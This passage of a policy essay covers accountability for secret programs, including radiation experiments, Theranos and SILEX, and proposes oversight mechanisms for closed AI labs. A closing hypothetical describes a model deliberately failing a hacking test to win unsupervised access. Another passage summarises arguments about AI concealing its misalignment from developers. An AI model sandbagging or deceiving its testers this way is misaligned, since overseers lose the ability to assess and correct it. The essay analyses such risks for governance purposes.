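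The committee identified nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. For most, it could find only fragments, usually without the subjects' names or doses, so it studied eight kinds of cases in depth. The injections were unusually well documented, largely because the AEC had interviewed the people involved in 1974 and kept the records. In 1973, the CIA deliberately destroyed records of its own human experiments, according to an interim report in the National Security Archive's collection.

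Most of the 4,000 experiments were less alarming than the plutonium injections. Doctors typically gave adults a small amount of a radioactive tracer, which probably did no physical harm. They often published the results. But some tracer studies raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would accept today, and in several other studies, patients died soon after receiving large doses of radiation.

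The committee also counted several hundred secret releases of radiation into the environment. Where researchers had reconstructed the doses, the releases were unlikely to have directly harmed the public. The worst physical harm the committee described was to uranium miners, at least several hundred of whom died of lung cancer. Government scientists studied the miners while they worked, but the government neither required the ventilation that would have protected them nor adequately warned them.

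### Judging people fifty years later

The committee had to decide how much to blame people who had followed the customs of their time. In 1946 an official wrote that injecting patients without their knowledge was in line with normal practice at the University of California hospital. To judge such conduct, the committee used three standards: basic moral principles already accepted in the 1940s, the government's policies at the time, and the medical profession's ethics.

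The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that officials and researchers were to blame for failing to protect people in experiments that could not help them, and less to blame when patients had some chance of benefiting. It held the Manhattan Project, the Atomic Energy Commission, their responsible officials and the doctors accountable for moral wrongs in the injections of radioactive material.

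Critics thought this was too gentle. In a 1998 article, the physician David Egilman and colleagues accused the committee of a "flight from responsibility" for excusing doctors who knew, or should have known, that they needed consent. Others objected that it recommended compensation for very few people and did not recommend the broad effort Markey had wanted to find former subjects and check their health.

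The critics are most persuasive about the officials. The AEC wrote down a consent rule and hid the experiments that broke it, so it could hardly claim it didn't know better. They are less persuasive about individual doctors whom nobody had told about the rule, and the Wilson memorandum shows how easily that could happen. The committee could not have found most of the subjects to notify them anyway, because the records didn't name them.

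By the time the committee reported on October 3, 1995, it was too late to hold many of the responsible people to account. Groves had been dead for 25 years. Clinton apologized to the subjects that day, but most Americans were watching the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial.

### The 1997 rules

The committee also found that the government could still conduct secret experiments on people, in some cases without their consent. Clinton responded in March 1997 with a memorandum, printed in the Federal Register's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). It directed agencies to write rules under which:

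- researchers could never waive informed consent in classified research, and would have to tell subjects that the project was classified
- researchers would have to name the sponsoring agency, except in some low-risk intelligence work
- each review board would include a cleared member from outside government
- any board member who opposed a project could appeal its approval to the head of the agency, and then to the White House science adviser

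The head of an agency also had to approve each project personally and report how many were under way. The White House would then publish the total.

The right of appeal is the best part of the memorandum. A single dissenter could force someone outside the agency to review a project, which the analysts on the Navy's A-12 could not do. The committee had asked for an independent panel made up entirely of cleared outsiders, but the White House offered one outsider on each board, according to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*. The White House also rejected an independent panel for secret releases into the environment, arguing that such releases were too rare to justify a new body.

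The memorandum gave subjects no right to sue if an agency ignored it. The agencies were supposed to finish their joint rules within a year but apparently never did. The Defense and Energy departments did put similar requirements into their own policies.

### Compensation

In November 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium, or to their families, an average of $400,000 each. The Department of Energy reported that by March 1997 the government had settled with all 16 families of plutonium patients that had come forward. The committee had also recommended compensating subjects of certain other experiments, but neither it nor the government could identify them.

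People exposed to fallout usually knew that a bomb had gone off, but they couldn't prove that it had caused a cancer that appeared decades later. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 removed the need for that proof. People who had lived in certain counties downwind of the Nevada test site and developed one of the listed diseases could receive $50,000. Uranium miners could receive $100,000, though at first they had to show a high level of exposure. The committee criticized this requirement because the records were often poor, and Congress relaxed it in 2000.

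The 1990 act left out New Mexicans exposed to fallout from the Trinity test. The Senate passed a bill to include them, but House Speaker Mike Johnson's opposition kept it from a House vote, the National Security Archive wrote in July 2024. The program had stopped taking claims in June 2024. Congress revived it in a budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. People who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962, and later developed a listed cancer, can now claim $100,000 if they apply by the end of 2027.

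| Case | Harm began | First disclosure | Government agreed to pay | Delay before disclosure | Delay before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1971, the scientific report | 1996 | 26 years | 51 years |
| Nevada fallout | 1951 | 1951, the tests but not the full risks | 1990 | None | 39 years |
| Trinity fallout | 1945 | 1945, the test but not the residents' doses | 2025 | Less than a month | 80 years |

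The longest delay was for Trinity. The government announced that test within weeks, but residents still had to find out that they had been exposed and persuade Congress to compensate them. A person who was 20 at the time of the test was 100 when the law passed. If a patient has died, surviving relatives can claim the money, but it can no longer pay for the patient's treatment.

### Sealed records and timed disclosure for AI labs

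Federal agencies are legally required to preserve their records, yet the committee still found large gaps in them. Private labs have no comparable general duty. SSI has to keep tax records, for example, and must save relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Otherwise it can mostly decide whether to keep an alarming test result or employees' messages about it. A company that bought SSI could discard these records.

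A lab could deposit sealed copies of its safety tests, incident reports and major decisions with an independent custodian. The copies should go there automatically as staff create the records. The AEC restricted the Chicago report only after an official had read it and thought about the lawsuit. If a lab's lawyers could review each record first, they would have the same opportunity to withhold it.

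If the lab considered some files too sensitive to hand over, it could give the custodian a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that a public formula calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the contents from the code. Investigators could later recalculate the code to check whether the lab had altered the file. But a fingerprint can't show that the original file was accurate, and it doesn't help if the lab has deleted the file.

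Escrow would add conditions for opening the deposit. Software customers already use it to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes out of business. A closed lab's agreement could let investigators open its records after a serious incident, a court order, a bankruptcy or a sale. The custodian could split the decryption key among five people so that any three together could open the files. At least three of the five should be independent of the lab and its investors, or the lab could block an investigation.

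The main objection to collecting a lab's secrets is that the collection would attract thieves. That is a good reason to leave out the model weights and the most valuable training code. An inquiry would first need to know what the lab had tested, what it had found and who had decided to continue. The lab could keep the weights itself and be required not to delete them.

Timed disclosure would publish records on a set date unless the lab persuaded someone outside it to extend the secrecy. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months. The US government automatically declassifies many records after 25 years, with exceptions, but that would be much too slow for AI. A lab could publish safety findings within a year and its methods after perhaps five, while the people who made the decisions were probably still working and could answer questions. Its safety rules should be public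 from the start, so that employees and outsiders can notice when the lab breaks them.

The published records would also need a permanent home outside the company. Clinton's committee sent more than a million pages to the National Archives, but other documents have become harder to get. In 2024 the National Security Archive reported that recent changes in Department of Energy policy had made it difficult to obtain copies of the postwar studies of Trinity's fallout.

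### Irreversible harm

Even complete records would be useless if a superintelligence killed everyone or permanently took control from people, because nobody would be able to investigate, assign blame or compensate victims. The Manhattan Project's physicists concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to review their calculations or punish them.

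A smaller disaster could still be too big for the company to pay for. If SSI caused $1 trillion in damage and could sell itself for its April 2025 valuation, the victims would recover about 3% of their losses:

$32 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 3.2%

Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. It has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because it can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help with harms that an insurer could cover, but no insurer could pay for human extinction.

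As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A lab would then pay for the danger while it still could, which would make retrospective accountability useful before the worst happened. But someone would have to detect the near miss and show a court how much worse it could have been. If the accident were confined to a closed lab's own computers, there might also be no injured person to sue.

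## Whether these mechanisms work without a government sponsor

In most of these cases, the people who could stop a secret program worked for the government that paid for it. SSI has raised about $7 billion, according to Globes, and no federal agency has announced a share in it. A skeptic could therefore argue that the precedents from weapons work are of little use for a closed lab:

1. The overseers of secret weapons work got their power from government funding, government ownership or classification law.
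2. A self-funded lab gives no government any of these powers.
3. Therefore, the same kinds of oversight won't work at such a lab unless something replaces those powers.

This describes SSI's current position fairly well. But some overseers of secret work never needed a government sponsor, and a law or a contract could replace one.

### Power that comes from a statute

The claim about weapons work holds for the strongest overseers. The CIA could hold Lockheed to a price because it was paying, and the nuclear safety board can enter the weapons plants because the plants' contractors work for the Energy Department. The claim is less accurate for the EPA, which inspected the Groom Lake base under a waste law that also covers private companies. A private owner could not have obtained the presidential exemption that kept the results secret.

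Drug regulation is a bigger problem for the skeptic, whose conclusion depends on the claim that nobody can supervise secret research without funding, owning or classifying it. The FDA does none of these things to the drug trials it regulates, yet it can halt them because a federal statute bans companies from shipping unapproved drugs and exempts research only on conditions the agency enforces. This example doesn't refute a narrower claim about weapons research, but that claim wouldn't be enough to support the skeptic's conclusion.

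Drug companies probably cooperate with the FDA partly because they eventually want its permission to sell, and a skeptic could object that SSI may never need such permission. But the duty to obey the FDA comes from giving someone the drug. A university doctor who wants to try an unapproved drug on a few patients, and has no plans to sell it, generally has to file the same application and obey the same orders as a drug company.

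Oversight doesn't require a government sponsor, but without one it usually requires a law that applies to the research itself. The United States has tried a weak version of this for AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies report on very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order also covered companies that were still planning such a run, whether or not they meant to release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

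### How SILEX became secret

A government can also gain the power to classify research it did not pay for. In the 1990s the Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers. The laser light is tuned to excite mainly the molecules containing uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, so that they are easier to separate from the rest. Arms control experts worried that a small laser plant would be easier to hide than other enrichment plants.

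In 1996 Silex licensed the process to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which the US government then owned and later privatized. Silex was based in Sydney, where US secrecy law did not automatically apply, so in 1999 the US and Australian governments signed an agreement to protect the technology. In June 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of the process under the Atomic Energy Act, apparently the first time it had done so with privately developed technology. The act covers information about producing enriched uranium regardless of who discovers it.

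Classification controlled who could learn about SILEX, but anyone who wanted to enrich uranium with it also needed a license. Global Laser Enrichment, a company that GE and Hitachi then controlled, received one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2012 for a plant in North Carolina that it never built. The commission could inspect the company and enforce the license's safety and security conditions without investing in the project.

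The commission was less willing to consider whether the plant should exist. In 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, asked it to require an assessment of how each new enrichment plant might help nuclear weapons spread. The commission refused, arguing that its existing rules dealt with the risk. Outside physicists could dispute this in general terms but couldn't examine the classified details.

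SILEX shows that the government can restrict a privately funded technology. But its authority to do so came from a law Congress had passed decades earlier, and no such law exists for AI. Ordinary classification rules cover only information the government owns, produces or controls. Officials can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a lab that relies on trade secrecy needn't apply for patents.

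The license is the useful part of the SILEX precedent. A secrecy law for AI would be a poor substitute for the missing government sponsor. It would give the government access but could also make it a crime for a worried researcher to call METR.

### What Theranos's overseers did

Private companies have their own overseers, mainly investors and directors. Theranos shows how badly these overseers can perform when a founder controls what they see. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. It published almost nothing about its device, citing trade secrets, yet raised more than $700 million.

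Holmes sent some investors a favorable report to which she had added the logo of the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer's own reviewer had been unimpressed, as the investors could have learned by calling the company. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the DeVos family, testified at Holmes's trial that her firm avoided checking too much because it might upset Holmes and lose its invitation to invest. At Walgreens, which offered Theranos tests in its drugstores, a consultant complained that he couldn't see the laboratory, but executives worried about losing the deal to their rival CVS, according to *Bad Blood* (2018) by the journalist John Carreyrou.

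The directors came close to removing Holmes once, in 2008, after two executives told a board member that she was exaggerating the company's expected revenue. They decided to replace her as chief executive, then changed their minds after she pleaded with them for about two hours. She soon fired both executives. Her later board was full of retired statesmen and military officers, few of whom knew anything about blood tests. By the end of 2013 her shares carried more than 99% of the votes, so the directors could advise her but could hardly have removed her against her will.

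Employees knew much more. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, who worked with the company's device, saw it fail quality checks and saw staff discard inconvenient results. Shultz complained to Holmes and, under a false name, to New York State's laboratory regulators. He also complained to his grandfather, former secretary of state George Shultz, who was on the board and believed Holmes. Both employees quit in April 2014. Theranos's lawyers later threatened them, and Tyler Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs.

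Carreyrou, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, got a tip in early 2015 from a pathologist who blogged. He found former employees who would talk, and in October he reported that Theranos had been using its own device for only about 15 of the more than 200 tests it sold. Rupert Murdoch controlled the *Journal*'s parent company and had invested roughly $125 million in Theranos, but he refused Holmes's requests to stop the story.

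Federal laboratory inspectors stopped the testing. A state inspector had visited in December 2013, but Theranos showed her only a room of conventional machines and kept its own devices behind another door. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived within days. They found in the quality records that 29% of the checks on the company's device had failed in one month. In January 2016 the agency declared that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. That July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes for two years from running a laboratory.

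Theranos's investors had a sponsor's power over money but made little use of it, partly because they were competing for a stake in the company. Employees had the evidence but needed someone who could act on it. Federal inspectors had no stake in the company and could demand its records and stop its tests.

But these inspectors had authority because Theranos was giving results to patients. Federal law exempts laboratories that test human samples only for research, so they might never have inspected a version of Theranos that never opened to the public. There is no evidence that SSI has misled anyone. Nvidia can also judge AI research far better than the DeVos family could judge a blood test, though it may not have looked at safety.

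### Contracts and investors' rights

Contracts could give private parties some of a sponsor's powers. Venture investors often get regular financial statements, a seat on the board, and a veto over major steps like selling the company. They could ask for similar rights over safety, such as prompt notice when a model deceives its testers or a veto over letting a new model run research unsupervised.

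Investors have to ask for oversight while they still have something the lab wants. SSI expected to get the extra computing power from Nvidia's investment within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A chip supplier loses much of its influence once it has delivered the hardware, but a cloud company keeps more because it can cut off a customer that breaks the rental terms. Google Cloud announced in 2025 that it would supply SSI with Google's AI chips, so at least one of SSI's suppliers may keep that influence.

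An investor that insists on strict terms may lose the deal to one that doesn't. An investor's interests also differ from the public's, because it can lose only what it put in, while its share of the profits from a superintelligence could be enormous. SSI could let an outside body enforce the safety terms, and could also deposit money that it would forfeit if it refused an inspection. It would have to volunteer, and presumably would only if it believed the scrutiny would help it.

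### The White House accord and the blocked bill

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

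1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives reports from the people doing it, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

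These commitments would suit a closed lab better than most laws because they begin during training. The board committee would also give an evaluator someone with authority to report to. But SSI did not sign, and nobody has reported that it has joined since. Nvidia, which signed and owns part of SSI, could ask SSI to adopt the same four layers before investing again, though the published commitments don't require Nvidia to do so.

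The accord sets no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start". Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. A public promise can have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but a lab with no consumers would have little to fear from that.

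The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to write safety plans, report incidents within 30 days (72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security), and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.

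Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected because he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for independent judges and limits on the growing variety of state laws. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). But he expected Congress to be away until after the November elections. There has been no report of the Senate passing the bill since.

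Even if the bill passed, its most important review might never happen at SSI, because the review is due 45 days before a model's release and SSI doesn't release models. The standards and incident reports could still apply.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). SSI would probably count as small by revenue but could count as large by computing power. Another House bill, from July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). That authority is closer to the FDA's power to halt a trial, but someone would first have to tell the government about the risk.

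*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. California's law covers some internal use, so a closed lab could have less supervision than it has now if the federal duties began at release. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress. The request about internal deployment is probably the most important one for a lab like SSI.

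The administration has meanwhile kept some of its own AI plans from the public. According to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026), in early October it had still not released a regulatory framework under an executive order that Trump had signed earlier in the year, and two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the framework.

### A sponsor that wants the project too much

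A sponsor may want a program too badly to restrain it, contrary to the skeptic's assumption. Groves treated an evacuation plan as propaganda because he wanted the bomb, and the Navy's managers defended the A-12 Avenger II after their own analysts had shown it was failing. The Atomic Energy Commission hid its experiments from the patients in them. Sponsors did cancel programs, usually over cost or performance and seldom to protect outsiders.

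The risk could be greater with superintelligence, since a government might see it as a decisive advantage over every rival. If so, a Defense Department that replaced SSI's private investors would have the power to stop the work but a strong reason to let it continue. Congress faced a similar conflict when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. For the same reason, an agency that licenses closed labs should not also be their customer.

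Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic about sponsors. In April 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to keep it secret for months while using it to automate research and build more capable systems.

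Kokotajlo's argument about control starts from the small number of people who would know about the project. A few dozen might be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some alignment failures are fairly harmless because developers can notice and fix them, but others lead the AI to prevent developers from noticing. Kokotajlo argues that a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic once a system more capable than people has broad access, and he expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few.

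His argument about power assumes that the safety work succeeds. The same small group would then control an obedient AI more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to take over the government, or merely to avoid prosecution for risks they took earlier. He thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted.

Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House, because this would protect the project. If a president learned of a secret AGI from a whistleblower, he might shut the project down. If he already knew and had agreed to help keep it from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the safety evidence and would hesitate to bring in many experts, since each could leak.

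This is a forecast, and Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in it. The Manhattan Project partly supports it. When Stimson told a few congressional leaders about the bomb, they helped him hide its cost from everyone else. Telling one powerful official can therefore be worse than telling nobody, if the official gains a reason to protect the project but no ability to judge it. (Kokotajlo writes that the project kept the bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He is right about Soviet spies but overlooks the congressional leaders Stimson told.)

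He used to think openness would make rivals race harder. He now believes they are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China would learn the main facts by spying. So he wants companies to publish their internal systems' capabilities, along with a safety case, a documented argument that the systems are not endangering the public. He would keep the models' weights secret, but give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use and let employees criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission.

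Readers replying to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raised a good objection, that American rivals can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. One commenter expected the disclosures to speed competitors up considerably by showing them which research works and by attracting investment. Another answered that people in the industry mostly know this already, and that what matters is whether a company with a bigger lead would use more of it for safety. The first commenter also worried that openness might hurt the more careful companies, if those are the ones that guard their secrets best.

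The two largely came to agree that a company could monitor a limited group of researchers for misuse, with people checking a small sample of their conversations with the model.

The objection about rivals is strongest for a lab like SSI, whose main asset may be an unusual idea. Proof that the idea works could redirect competitors' research even without the details. The lab therefore has reason to describe a system's capabilities publicly only in general terms and to share the method with only a few evaluators, but not to hide evidence that the system is dangerous. Ten thousand researchers would outnumber SSI's employees 200 to 1, so the group would have to be much smaller.

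A different reply to the argument about power argues that whoever sets a superintelligence's goals holds the power. On this view, informing the president merely moves that power from the developers to him, and no existing process could give humanity as a whole a real say. Another reader hoped that if Sutskever's lab built superintelligence first, he would ignore the government's orders at the last minute and make the AI work for everyone. He might, but nobody could check his intentions beforehand or correct him afterward. Openness would at least let other people object before someone took control of a superintelligence, though it would not settle who should have that control.

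### A hypothetical case of deception

Suppose a private California lab has fifty employees, no revenue and no government contract. It has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and wants to let the model run experiments unsupervised. Two safety researchers first test how well the model can hack, and it does badly. A week later they read its working notes and discover that it recognized the test and failed on purpose to get more access.

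The lab may have to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires developers of models this large to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, but this test measured hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply. The lab's managers would be the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased, and they could argue that it hadn't because their researchers caught the model. The law's fines for failing to report apply only to developers above its revenue threshold, so this lab wouldn't be fined.

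No general federal law requires a report. Executives have a duty under corporate law to bring serious warnings to the board, but shareholders enforce it through lawsuits, usually after the damage is done. The lab also can't mislead investors when it sells them shares, which is what a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of doing at Theranos. But a lab that isn't raising money could often say nothing.

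The company owns its secrets, so it may share them with almost anyone. Its researchers have less freedom. SB 53 protects them if they warn the state attorney general or federal authorities about risks, because assessing those risks is their job. The company can probably fire them if they call an outside evaluator without permission.

The chief executive could halt the work immediately. The board could order him to, unless he controls the board, and a cloud provider might be able to cut off the lab's access to computers. An investor could stop the work only if its contract allowed it to. California could ask questions, but SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the model's development.

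Now suppose instead that the Defense Department had paid for the model under a classified contract.

| Question | Self-funded lab | Lab with a government sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be told? | Possibly California; in principle, the board | The sponsor, if the contract covers such incidents |
| Who may be told? | Anyone the company chooses; certain officials, by the researchers | Cleared officials, an inspector general and, through set channels, Congress |
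| Who could halt the work? | The chief executive, the board, perhaps a cloud provider | The same people and the sponsor |

A government sponsor would have a simple way to intervene. A standard clause in federal research contracts lets the government order a contractor to stop work for 90 days, and it can then cancel the contract. But the order covers only work the government pays for. A lab that also had billions of dollars from investors might continue with a similar model of its own.

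The sponsor would also have to want to stop the work. If officials believed a Chinese lab was a few months behind, they might accept the managers' assurance that the problem had been fixed. The researchers could still go to an inspector general, but they could no longer show their evidence to an AI expert who lacked a clearance. A licensing agency with its own technical staff could halt the work in either version, and it would not need the model to succeed.

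Everyone in this story depends on the two researchers having read the notes. SB 53 didn't require them to, and a sponsor's contract would require it only if someone had thought to include that term.
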